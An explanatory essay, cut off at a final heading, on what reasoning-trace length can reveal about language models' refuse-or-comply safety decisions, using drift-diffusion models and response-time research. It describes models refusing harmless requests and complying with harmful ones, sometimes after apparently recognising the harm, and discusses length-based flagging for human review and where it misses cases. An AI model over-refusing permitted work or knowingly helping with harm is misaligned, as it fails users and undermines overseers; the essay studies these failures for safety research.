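# What reasoning length can and cannot reveal about a model's safety decisions

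## What trace length is supposed to show

Language models generate text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each new one depends on the prompt and everything generated so far. An ordinary chat model starts its answer right after the user's prompt. Before answering, a reasoning model generates a passage, usually between special markers, that restates the request and works through possible approaches. This passage is the reasoning trace, and trace length is the number of tokens in it.

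Trace length attracts attention partly because outsiders often have little other evidence. OpenAI hides the raw trace from developers who build on its models, but it reports the number of reasoning tokens and bills for them. The count ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, according to its guide. The sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of the guide, lists 1,186 output tokens, including 1,024 reasoning tokens. Customers can request a summary of the reasoning but cannot read the tokens themselves. They can also raise or lower the count with an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons.

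A safety decision is a model's choice between refusing and complying with a request that may be harmful. The model can get it wrong in two ways. Harmful compliance is helping with a request it should have refused, such as one for help stealing an identity. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, since a model that refused everything would avoid harmful compliance but would be useless for harmless requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) therefore measures both, using 2,500 harmful prompts to test for harmful compliance and 2,885 benign prompts to test for over-refusal.

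A model without a reasoning trace has to decide whether to refuse at the point where the prompt ends and the answer begins, because the first words are already "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that a model with a trace could decide before the trace starts, at any point inside it, or at the step from the trace to the answer.

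Suppose a reasoning model receives two harmful requests and complies with both. It generates 80 tokens of reasoning, perhaps four sentences, before the first answer and 2,000 tokens, or about three pages, before the second. What can we infer from these two lengths about how the model came to help?

The lengths are plausible. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which presents a method for training models to reason about safety, gives examples in which the model refused a hate-speech prompt after 245 tokens and used 593 on a question about removing a driver-assistance system. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, gave six reasoning models the same content-moderation task and recorded mean traces from 304 tokens, for OpenAI's o3, to 2,101, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B. A 2,000-token trace on that task would be about average for Qwen but more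 than six times the average for o3. Because whether a trace counts as long depends on the model, the invented pair comes from a single model at a single effort setting.

### The tempting readings

Someone who sees only the two lengths and the two outcomes will probably reach for one of these:

1. Short means reflex, and long means deliberation.
2. Long means inner conflict: something in the model pulled towards refusing and something else towards helping.
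3. A short harmful compliance means that the safety check never ran.
4. A long harmful compliance means that the model chose harm knowingly.

The contrast between reflex and deliberation comes from dual-process theories in psychology, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, effortful System 2. Some researchers apply it directly to language models. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models intuition as a short chain of thought or an immediate response, and deliberation as a long chain. This is a reasonable way to model human thinking, but it doesn't justify concluding that a reflex produced an unfamiliar 80-token trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which itself tabulates the two systems by speed and effort, also reports an objection from the psychologists Keren and Schul that the supposed marks of each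 system don't always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. A model can name the harm, consider the user's stated excuse and reject it in 80 tokens, and it can spend 2,000 tokens planning the layout of an answer.

People still make this inference readily. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 participants do writing and advice tasks with the same model, GPT-4o, and delayed the start of each response by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The model did no extra work during the delay, but participants rated the responses as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31% attributed it to the AI thinking or processing. Chatbot users in *Watching AI Think* (2026) likewise took displayed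 thinking time as a sign of effort, and it affected how much they trusted the advice. These effects are modest, but the inference was unfounded or at least unchecked in each case.

The idea that long deliberation signals inner conflict also has a precedent in research on people. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) compares a moral choice to a tug-of-war, which ends quickly if one motive is much stronger and drags on if the two are nearly equal. Participants were told about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One decided at once what to do, and the other decided only after long deliberation. Participants judged the quick man to have the worse character when both men kept the money, and the better character when both handed it in. They took a quick decision as a sign of certainty, and therefore of unmixed motives.

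By that standard, the 80-token compliance in the invented pair looks worse, because the model helped without hesitation. But if the safety check never ran, the same response looks more like an accident. The 2,000-token compliance is also ambiguous, since it is milder if the model nearly refused but more serious if it identified the harm and helped anyway.

Psychology experiments have produced the same reversal. Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2000 that people judged a hospital director more harshly the longer he deliberated over whether to pay for a child's life-saving surgery. Critcher and colleagues reran the version in which he lets the child die, using the original description of his decision, and found the opposite. Among their 181 students, punitiveness toward the quick director was 4.15 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.39 toward the slow one. These results concern what observers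 infer from speed. Critcher and colleagues leave open what speed really signals, and note that a person may decide fast simply because they haven't understood the decision.

Both readings of harmful compliance have some evidence from models, but that evidence isn't about length. *RAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more safely, offers evidence for the missing safety check. It split traces into sentences, marked which ones dealt with safety, and compared successful attacks with attacks that the model refused. Refusals contained a markedly higher share of safety reasoning, and the share fell as the attacks grew more complex. So it is plausible that some harmful compliances happen because the model barely considers harm. But a share depends on the length of the trace as well as the amount of safety reasoning in it. If 60 of the 80 tokens in the short trace and 100 of the 2,000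 in the long trace concern safety, the shares are 75% and 5%. By this measure, the long trace is more likely to be the one where the safety check hardly ran, even though it contains more safety reasoning.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) lends support to the idea that models knowingly do harm. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to score how strongly the model was heading for refusal at each token. In the failures they describe, the score stayed high through most of the reasoning and then dropped abruptly at the last tokens, after which the model complied. They conclude that the model recognised the harm. It may have, but a high refusal score followed by compliance does not establish that the model chose to comply in full knowledge, and the drop could equally come from a fault in the transition from trace to answer. The researchers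 found this pattern with the probe and could not have found it by counting tokens.

### What a correct reading would be worth

If one of these readings were right, a developer would know where to intervene. If short harmful compliances happen because the model never checked for harm, the developer should train it to raise the question of harm in its opening sentences. If long ones happen because the model recognised the harm and then overrode that concern, more practice at recognising harm would not help, and the developer should work on the later reasoning or the step from reasoning to answer.

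Getting this right matters because the remedies conflict. *RAPO* argues for more safety reasoning, particularly against complex attacks. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. A developer trying to fix the 2,000-token compliance would add reasoning if they followed the first paper and shorten it if they followed the second.

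Platforms could also use trace length to decide which cases go to a human reviewer, and Davidson suggests flagging decisions with long traces for closer scrutiny. Davidson showed 1,854 people, and then the six models, pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate a hate-speech policy. Depending on the model, its choice matched the human participant's 75–95% of the time on the fifth of pairs where it reasoned least, but only 51–63% of the time on the fifth where it reasoned most. Random choices would match 50% of the time. The method only requires counting tokens, which makes it attractive for a platform with millions of decisions to make. Davidson acknowledges that the pairs had no correct answer, that only one person judged each, and that length tracked human difficulty much better for kinds of cases than for individual ones.

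Choosing between two posts also differs from deciding whether to help someone. A reviewer who applied the rule to safety decisions would receive the 2,000-token compliance but never see the 80-token one. That is sensible if long traces mark the doubtful cases. But if short harmful compliances are the ones where the model didn't check the request, the reviewer would miss the cases they most need to see.

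### Three questions that length might answer

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish how hard the prompt was, when the outcome became fixed, and what process the model used to reach it.

Trace length is strongest as evidence of how difficult a request is. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* aims to train models to reason briefly about clear-cut harm and at more length about ambiguous requests. The lengths it reports follow that pattern, with hate speech shortest and categories such as unqualified advice longest. In Davidson's experiment, traces grew by 51–306% when both posts contained the same slur, so that the most obvious cue no longer distinguished them. If this holds for safety decisions generally, the request with the 2,000-token trace was probably harder to classify than the one with the 80-token trace, but the lengths alone don't show what the model did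 with either request.

The length of a trace doesn't show when the model settled on refusing or complying. In a trace of 2,000 tokens, the outcome might stay open until the last paragraph. Or there might be an early commitment point, a place after which the final refusal or compliance almost never changes, followed by 1,900 or so tokens that made no difference to the outcome. Early commitment is plausible because Ri and colleagues could predict the eventual refusal or compliance from a model's internal state at the first token of the trace, with up to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on refusals and on compliances).

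Trace length bears least directly on the process a model uses, which is what the tempting readings of length are about. In Davidson's data, the traces of five of the six models did not spread around a single typical length, and most of the models seemed to have one cluster of short traces and another of long ones. The two clusters might reflect a fast system and a slow system, but as Davidson says, one process applied to a mixture of easy and hard pairs could also produce them.

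How hard a request is and whether the model weighs it can also vary independently. The 2,000-token request might have been hard, with a habit from training fixing the outcome at the first sentence. The 80-token request might have been easy, and the model might still have weighed it in four sentences, though badly.

### Why psychology's record matters

Psychologists have long used durations to infer hidden processes. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders measured how long people took to react to a signal, and how long they took when they also had to choose between responses. He subtracted the first time from the second to estimate how long choosing took. His method assumed that adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged, but later experiments showed that this is often false. Someone looking at the invented pair is in much the same position, because they can see the outcome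 and the duration but not what happened in between.

Some evidence from human decisions supports treating decision time as a sign of preference strength. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, note that people often choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, predicts this pattern. People also use decision time to infer what others prefer. Participants in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* inferred a stronger preference when a decision-maker had deliberated for less time. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, found that observers could learn something about how others weigh their own interests against other people's without relying on the choices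 themselves.

Speed alone does not show which process produced a choice. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, distinguish the claim that intuitive choices are fast from the claim that fast choices are intuitive. The first can be true while the second is false, because easy choices are also fast, whatever process produces them.

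Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 harmful compliances are reflexes and the other 80 are deliberate. Suppose also that 90% of the reflexes leave a short trace, and that half of the deliberate compliances do too because their prompts were easy. Then 18 short traces come from reflexes and 40 come from deliberation. Anyone who took a short trace as a sign of a reflex would be wrong in 40 cases out of 58, or 69% of the time, even though 90% of reflexes leave short traces.

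Researchers who compare models with people now make the same inference from token counts. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call this process-trace linking, the assumption that features of a trace, such as its length, correspond to human response times or mental effort. They consider it promising but warn that a difference in length, like a difference in response time, need not mean a difference in mechanism. Unlike response time, trace length can also increase merely because the instructions call for a certain format.

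## The drift-diffusion model and what a decision time contains

Several quantities determine a response time, and psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to estimate them separately. An average time reveals little by itself because, under the model, decision-makers who are fairly accurate, almost always right, or no better than chance can all take equally long on average.

### How the model works

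Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, analysed a task in which people watch a field of dots and report which way some of them are moving together, left or right, while the rest move at random. A single glimpse gives weak evidence, so in the model the viewer adds up evidence from successive glimpses. The running total rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left", and the viewer answers when it reaches the upper or lower limit.

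Five quantities determine the choice and the time:

- The drift rate, v, is the average speed and direction in which the total moves. It is high when most of the dots move together and zero when the evidence favours neither answer.
- The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two limits, which sit at 0 and a. Wider boundaries mean more caution, because the viewer needs more evidence before answering.
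- The starting point is where the total begins. A start nearer one boundary is a prior lean towards that answer.
- The noise, s, is the size of the random variation in the evidence from one instant to the next.
- The non-decision time is the part of the response time that goes on anything else, such as taking in the picture and pressing a key.

Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate drift and boundary separation with a counter that moves up or down one step at a time. It starts at 10, with boundaries at 0 and 20. If each step has a 60% chance of going up, the standard random-walk formulas give an average of 48 steps, and the counter ends at 0, the wrong boundary, in 1.7% of runs. With a 55% chance, which represents weaker evidence, the average rises to 76 steps and the error rate to 12%. If the evidence stays that weak but the boundaries are only 12 apart, the average falls to 32 steps and the error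 rate rises to 23%. Both changes make errors more common, but weaker evidence slows decisions while closer boundaries speed them up.

### From word lists to traffic

Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, traces the idea behind the model to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published an efficient procedure for deciding between two hypotheses from noisy data. Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, used the idea to explain how people recognise words they have studied. In this theory, a person compares a test word with all the remembered words at once. Each comparison has a running count that rises with every matching feature and falls with every mismatch. The person says "yes" as soon as one count reaches the upper boundary, but can say "no" only when every count has reached the lower one. Ratcliff included a parameter for the time spent encoding the word and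 making the response, and he fitted the whole distribution of response times as well as the averages. He also let the drift rate vary between trials, which helps to explain why errors are often slow.

Neuroscientists later found a similar pattern in monkeys doing the dot task. As Krajbich describes, activity in the neurons that control eye movements rose faster when more dots moved together, and it reached the same level just before each choice. Researchers now use the model mostly as a measuring tool. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* mentions its use in studying the effects of ageing, alcohol and attention deficit disorder, and *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews its use for decisions in traffic.

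### Three decisions that take the same time

The formulas are simplest when the total starts midway between the boundaries and the drift points towards the correct answer:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(va/2s²)

The error formula gives odds of exp(va/s²) to 1 for a right answer, so the odds improve with stronger evidence or more caution and worsen with noise. The time formula divides the average net distance the total moves by its average speed, v. The total finishes a/2 above its start when the answer is right and a/2 below when it is wrong, so the average net distance is a/2 times (1 − 2 × the error rate). The tanh term equals the part in brackets. When v is zero, only noise moves the total and the mean time becomes a²/4s², so doubling the distance between the boundaries quadruples the time.

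Evidence has no natural unit, so doubling v, a and s together doesn't change the model's predictions, and researchers have to fix one of them. Many set s to 0.1, while *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which presents a new method for fitting the model, sets it to 1. With s at 1, these three settings have the same mean decision time. The spreads come from the variance formula in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016).

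| | Drift v | Boundary separation a | Mean decision time | Standard deviation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair judge | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 12% |
| Near-certain judge | 2 | 3.06 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.2% |
| Coin toss | 0 | 1.745 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 50% |

The near-certain judge requires about 50% more evidence than the fair judge but gathers it twice as fast. The coin toss has no evidence, so noise alone moves the total to a boundary. Someone who knows only that the average decision took 0.76 seconds cannot tell which of the three produced it. A single decision time reveals even less, because individual times vary so much that the three sets overlap heavily.

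### How to tell them apart

The shares of each choice distinguish these three cases, even when nobody knows the right answer. Someone who faces the same question many times and splits 88 to 12 is not choosing at random. In *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, Wang and Zaman (2016) asked 42 supervised students and 164 unsupervised online workers to choose between pairs of films, mathematicians and other items. The students took about two seconds to choose between Gauss and L'Hôpital, and picked Gauss 89% of the time. Across all pairs, the online workers averaged 2.11 seconds, against 3.18 for the students, but their choices were closer to random. They chose the less popular item in a pair 30% of the time, compared with 21% for the students. A two-second decision could therefore reflect a strong preference or a lack of interest.

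Choice shares and a mean time still aren't enough to work out the drift rate and the distance between the boundaries when the non-decision time is unknown. Suppose a person makes 12% errors and takes 0.76 seconds on average. These figures fit the fair judge if all of that time is spent deciding. They also fit someone with a drift rate of 2 and boundaries 1 apart, who decides in 0.19 seconds on average and spends the other 0.57 seeing the picture and pressing the key.

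The spread of the times can distinguish the fair judge from the fast decider. If the non-decision time is constant, the standard deviation is 0.58 for the fair judge and 0.15 for the fast decider. *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy* (Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove, 2024) gives equations for calculating the model's parameters from the accuracy, mean and variance. The 12% error rate fixes the product of v and a at 2, and the variance then determines v. Together these give the mean decision time, and the rest of the observed mean is non-decision time.

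The full distribution of response times can distinguish between changes that raise the mean by the same amount. Ratcliff and McKoon compare the 10th and 90th percentiles. When the drift rate falls, the 90th percentile typically rises about four times as much as the 10th, compared with only about twice as much when the boundaries widen.

Researchers also test whether the parameters mean what their names suggest, using conditions designed to change one parameter at a time. Ratcliff and McKoon could explain the effect of making the dot task harder by changing only the drift rate, and the effect of telling people to be fast or accurate by changing only the boundaries. *Modeling violations of the race model inequality in bimodal paradigms* describes a similar test by Voss and colleagues, who had people tell two colours apart. They made the colours more alike in one condition, asked for extra care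 in another, and in a third changed how people had to respond, which should affect only the non-decision time.

### Mapping the model onto refuse and comply

A safety decision also has two outcomes, so on paper the model carries over easily:

| Part of the model | Possible counterpart in a safety decision |
|---|---|
| Upper and lower boundary | Refusing and complying |
| Drift rate | How clearly the request looks harmful (upwards) or harmless (downwards) |
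| Boundary separation | How much the model has to weigh before it settles |
| Starting point | A lean towards refusing or complying that training or instructions created before the request arrived |
| Noise | Randomness in the choice of each token |
| Non-decision time | Tokens that restate the request, plan the answer or follow a required format |

Harmful compliance then occurs when the process reaches the lower boundary on a harmful request, and over-refusal occurs when it reaches the upper boundary on a harmless one.

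The map is attractive because it separates changes that look alike from outside. Take the fair judge's settings, where the evidence is equally strong for harmful and harmless requests and each kind of error occurs 12% of the time. Suppose extra training then moves the starting point halfway from the middle to the refusal boundary. Harmful compliance falls to 3%, over-refusal rises to 36%, and the mean decision time on harmful requests drops from 0.76 to 0.44. The evidence is exactly as strong as before, so the model has not become better at recognising harm, though a developer might take the quicker and more reliable refusals as proof that it had. If the developer had instead widened the distance between the boundaries from 2 to 3 and left the starting point in the middle, both error rates would have fallen to about 5% and the mean time would have risen to 1.36.

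Other mappings are possible. *Knowing When to Move* also describes models with a single boundary, which predict only when one action happens. Refusal could work like that, with the model complying by default unless the evidence for refusing reaches the boundary during the trace. A long trace that ends in harmful compliance would then show only that the boundary wasn't reached, not that anything favoured complying. Ratcliff's original theory suggests another mapping, in which a model checks a request against several rules and might refuse after finding one violation, but complies only after every check has finished. Compliant traces would then tend to be longer even if harmless requests were no harder to judge.

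### Where the map is doubtful

*Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists four assumptions of the diffusion model: evidence accumulates continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant over time, and responses are fast. Ratcliff and McKoon limit the model to decisions with mean times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds and give reasoning tasks as an example of what it does not cover. Psychologists have since applied accumulation models beyond that limit. *Thinking in Vain* fits one to 151 people who had to weigh a stereotype against statistical information, and most of them gave the stereotype far too much weight. But Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, conclude that a full account of response times in choices between gambles would also have to model how people gather information. Reasoning traces raise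 the same difficulty, because a language model deciding how to respond to a request also generates the considerations it weighs.

Safety decisions may well have more than one stage. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tracks a medical language model's internal signals token by token. Signs of a safety concern appeared while the model was still reading 11 of the 14 requests that it went on to refuse, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only when the model began its answer. The unsafe requests that it helped with raised the same safety concerns, but no refusal signal formed. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single total in which recognising harm and moving towards refusal are the same thing.

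A deeper problem is that generated text feeds back into the process. In the dot task, the viewer's opinion so far doesn't affect the dots, but in a reasoning trace, a sentence such as "this is probably for a security course" becomes part of the evidence for whatever follows. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, observed this feedback in a task that closely resembles evidence accumulation. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A model could solve the task by keeping a running difference between the two counts. When the models answered directly, they gave too much weight to the last few letters and mostly scored no better than an uninformed guess. When they reasoned first, they did better and weighted the letters almost equally. In the traces the researchers examined closely, the models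 went back over the letters, wrote out counts and then attended to those counts when they answered.

Feedback could mislead someone who fits the standard model. Take the coin toss, with no evidence either way, and suppose that the first sentence of the trace favours refusing or complying at random, then acts as evidence for that side with a drift of 1. About 85% of traces will end where their first sentence pointed. Over many runs the outcomes still split evenly, but the mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.61. An analyst who assumes a constant drift would see the even split, infer zero drift, and explain the shorter time by boundaries that are about 1.57 apart instead of 1.745. The analyst would then mistake the effect of the first sentence for a drop in the model's caution.

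Xue and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a token is not a unit of evidence. Their models' traces grew markedly with the number of letters, but shrank much less as one letter's lead became clearer. An accumulator with a fixed boundary could have stopped once the lead was large enough, but these models went through the whole list. A request with many parts might likewise get a long trace even if it is obviously harmful. Some tokens add nothing new. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found more repeated phrases in wrong traces than in right ones on a relational reasoning task, after controlling for length.

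A reasoning trace can also continue after the decision is made. In the drift-diffusion model, reaching a boundary ends the process by definition, but a trace ends only when the language model generates an end marker or reaches a token limit. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier findings that decisions settle early in the trace and that the remaining text has little effect on the answer, an assumption its own experiments re-examine. For safety decisions, Ri and colleagues report that passages that look like deliberation had only limited influence on the final response. The drift-diffusion model's non-decision time could account for the text after the decision if that text had a constant length. But its length probably depends on the outcome, because a language model that has decided to help may go on to plan a long answer, while one that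 has decided to refuse has little to plan.

The assumption of a constant drift rate looks doubtful for at least some models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports a late drop in the refusal score for poorly aligned models, which a steady drift towards a fixed boundary would not normally produce. Better-aligned models, such as Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. But the score comes from a probe and may not measure accumulated evidence. Krajbich lists similar open disputes about human decisions, over whether the boundaries close in over time and whether evidence leaks away.

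### What researchers could check

Some of the drift-diffusion model's assumptions are easier to check in language models than in people. *Divide-and-Conquer* explains that the drift-diffusion model treats trials as independent, although people remember earlier questions and get tired. A researcher can give a language model the same request 500 times in fresh conversations, with random sampling switched on, and nothing carries over between runs. This produces a refusal share and a full distribution of trace lengths for that one request, so differences between prompts don't affect either. If the researcher can also locate the commitment point in each trace, the number of tokens before it would be a better stand-in for decision time than the length of the whole trace.

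We can also test whether a control changes only one parameter. An effort setting may widen the boundaries, but *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of bias under different reasoning budgets, warns that the budget controls reasoning less directly than it appears to. The study therefore measured the tokens that models actually used.

Under the drift-diffusion model, if more effort only widens the boundaries and the language model starts without a strong lean, it should refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, and its longest traces should grow about twice as much as its shortest. If the refusal shares stay the same and every trace grows by a similar amount, the effort setting is adding non-decision tokens. If refusals become more common for both kinds of request, extra effort has probably shifted the language model's lean towards refusing.

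## Fast errors, slow errors and what produces them

Errors are called fast if they take less time on average than correct choices, and slow if they take more. A single process can produce both patterns, and so can pooling easy prompts with hard ones. An analyst therefore can't tell from this comparison alone whether a model helped with a harmful request out of carelessness, as fast errors might suggest, or after a struggle, as slow ones might.

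### Why right and wrong choices should take equally long

In the simplest drift-diffusion model, the total starts midway between the boundaries and every parameter is fixed. Errors and correct choices then take exactly the same time on average. A slow decision is no more likely to be right than a quick one, even though it draws on more evidence, because the total stops at the same boundary however long it takes to get there. A decision after a hundred glimpses therefore rests on the same net evidence as one after ten.

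The times are equal because every path from the midpoint to the correct boundary has a mirror image that reaches the wrong boundary at the same moment. The drift makes the original path more likely than its mirror image by a factor of exp(va/s²), which depends on where the two paths end but not on how long they take. For the fair judge of the previous section, with v = 1, a = 2 and s = 1, there are about 7.4 correct choices for every error, both among decisions that take 0.3 seconds and among those that take 3 seconds. Errors and correct choices therefore have the same distribution of times, and so the same mean.

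Krajbich notes that psychologists once counted this prediction against the model because real data rarely matched it. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, summarise earlier studies that found fast errors mainly when the task was easy and people were under pressure to be quick, and slow errors mainly when the task was hard and accuracy mattered. If response times for errors and correct answers differ, at least one of the simplest model's assumptions must be false.

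### Slow errors from a mixture of prompts

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. The decision boundaries are 2 apart, the noise is 1, and each decision starts midway between the boundaries. Half of the requests are blatant, with a drift rate of 2 towards refusal, and the other half are subtle, with a drift rate of 0.5.

| | Refused (right) | Complied (wrong) | Mean time if refused | Mean time if complied |
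|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 blatant requests | 491 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 500 subtle requests | 366 | 134 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All 1,000 | 857 | 143 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Within each kind of request, harmful compliance takes no longer than correct refusal. It takes about a third longer in the pooled figures because 94% of it comes from subtle requests, compared with 43% of correct refusals. The model handled every subtle request in the same way, whether it ended up refusing or complying, so the slow errors are an item effect, meaning that the extra time comes from the prompts. A developer who saw only the pooled figures might wrongly think that the model wavered before it helped.

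Ratcliff and Rouder illustrate the same effect with two drift rates, one giving 95% accuracy in 400 milliseconds and the other 80% in 600. When the responses are pooled, errors average 560 milliseconds and correct choices 491. In their model, the drift rate also varies when the same item is repeated, because a person may remember a word better or pay more attention to a picture on one occasion than on another. A reasoning trace could vary in this way too, if its first sentences made the harm clear in some runs and obscured it in others. Slow errors would then appear even in repeated runs of a single prompt.

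This explanation needs a limit on how drift rates can vary between trials. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, cite a proof by Jones and Dzhafarov that evidence with no noise within a trial can match any set of choices and response times if it varies freely between trials. Ratcliff and Rouder limit the variation by assuming that drift rates follow a normal distribution.

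They also suspect that decisions lasting much longer than a second involve several attempts, because the first produced no answer or one held with too little confidence. If reasoning traces work like this, the longest ones will come disproportionately from requests that the model could not settle on the first attempt. Errors would be slow because those requests are hard, even if each further attempt improved the model's chances of deciding correctly.

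### Boundaries that narrow with time

Slow errors can also appear when the prompt and the drift rate are fixed, if the decision-maker accepts weaker evidence as time passes. Suppose the fair judge's boundaries start 2 apart and have narrowed to 1 apart by the time a slow decision ends. The chance of being right falls from 88% (odds of 7.4 to 1) for the earliest decisions to 73% (2.7 to 1) for the slow one. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed problem and symmetric boundaries, accuracy falls with decision time if and only if the boundaries narrow.

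They also explain why narrowing the boundaries can be sensible. Imagine a person who loses a fixed amount of reward for every moment of thought. If this person knows how far apart two options are in value, but not which is better, a total that is still near zero after a long time is just noise, and the best policy is to keep the same boundaries. A person who doesn't know how far apart the options are should read the same total as a sign that they are nearly equal. Choosing the wrong one would then lose little reward, so further thought isn't worthwhile. The best boundaries for this person eventually shrink to zero.

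The argument transfers poorly to safety decisions, because a request that seems equally likely to be harmful or harmless may still be dangerous to get wrong, while picking the wrong one of two snacks that seem equally good hardly matters. But a deadline can also make boundaries change over time, and a token limit could have that effect on a reasoning model.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested their theory on 39 hungry people, who each made 100 choices between foods they had already rated. Narrowing boundaries fitted significantly better than constant ones for all but three people. The raw times give weaker support. Only 12 people had a significant difference in time between errors and correct choices, although all 12 were slower when wrong. The researchers suggest there were too few errors to detect a difference in the rest.

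Their theory also covers the combination of narrowing boundaries and mixed difficulty. If drift rates vary between problems in a normal distribution centred on zero, accuracy falls with time even when the boundaries are constant. The boundaries would have to widen at a particular rate to keep accuracy level. An analyst who pools problems therefore cannot infer from slow errors that the boundaries narrowed.

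Getting the boundaries wrong can also create false evidence of control. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that had been taken as evidence that people lower their decision threshold on difficult trials to invigorate a response. Confounds in the task, thresholds that fall over time and a different form of evidence accumulation could explain the result without that kind of control.

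### Leans, guesses and changes of caution

A starting lean makes errors fast in one direction and slow in the other. Take the fair judge with the lean towards refusal from the previous section, which starts 0.5 from refusing and 1.5 from complying. The standard formulas for the time to reach each boundary give these means:

| Request and response | Share of such requests | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
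| Harmful, refused (right) | 97% | 0.42 |
| Harmful, complied (wrong) | 3% | 0.99 |
| Harmless, complied (right) | 64% | 0.99 |
| Harmless, refused (wrong) | 36% | 0.42 |

Over-refusals are fast errors and harmful compliances are slow ones, but one process with one setting produced them all. The model weighed harmless and harmful requests in the same way, from a starting point that favoured refusal. The time depends on which boundary the total reaches, so a mistaken refusal takes exactly as long as a correct one. The difference in speed could easily be misread as the model refusing harmless requests by reflex and talking itself into helping with harmful ones.

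Combining the two types of error hides the fact that harmful compliance, the more serious error, is slow. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, errors average 0.46 and correct choices 0.65, because 92% of the errors are over-refusals, which are fast. An analyst who looked only at these averages would report that errors are fast.

A lean that varies from run to run makes errors fast, even if its average is zero. Suppose that all the requests are harmful, and the total starts near refusal in half of the runs and equally near compliance in the other half. Errors again average 0.46 and correct refusals 0.65, because most errors come from runs that started near compliance and had only a short distance to cover.

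Ratcliff and Rouder found that the same person could make errors that were faster than correct answers on easy trials and slower on hard ones. Three students judged whether squares of black and white pixels were bright or dark, over ten 35-minute sessions. When the instructions stressed accuracy, one student took about 450 milliseconds to answer correctly on the clearest squares and 350 to 400 when wrong. On harder squares, correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and errors took 900 to 1,000. The drift-diffusion model could fit both patterns once the starting point and the drift rate varied between trials. On clear squares, the evidence is so strong that errors usually occur only when the process starts near the wrong boundary, which makes them fast. On harder squares, more of the errors come from trials with unusually weak evidence, which makes them slow.

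Quick guesses are another source of fast errors. If the fair judge guesses at random after 0.1 seconds in a tenth of decisions, errors average 0.55 seconds and correct choices 0.72. We can sometimes distinguish guessing from a varying start by looking at the fastest decisions. Random guesses are right half the time, but in the varying-start example even the fastest decisions are right 73% of the time, and accuracy rises towards 88% among the slowest. The two are harder to tell apart when the start is closer to a boundary, because a decision that needs almost no evidence is practically a guess.

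Variation in caution also makes errors faster than correct choices on average. If the drift rate is always 1, but the boundaries are 1 apart for half of the decisions and 3 apart for the other half, errors take 0.40 on average and correct choices 0.87, because decisions with narrower boundaries are both faster and more often wrong. An analyst could create this pattern by pooling traces from a low and a high effort setting, if more effort widens the boundaries, or by pooling models whose boundaries differ. Similarly, Fudenberg and colleagues expect people who find thinking burdensome to answer sooner and be wrong more often than others, even if each person's own quick decisions are their most accurate.

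### One process or two

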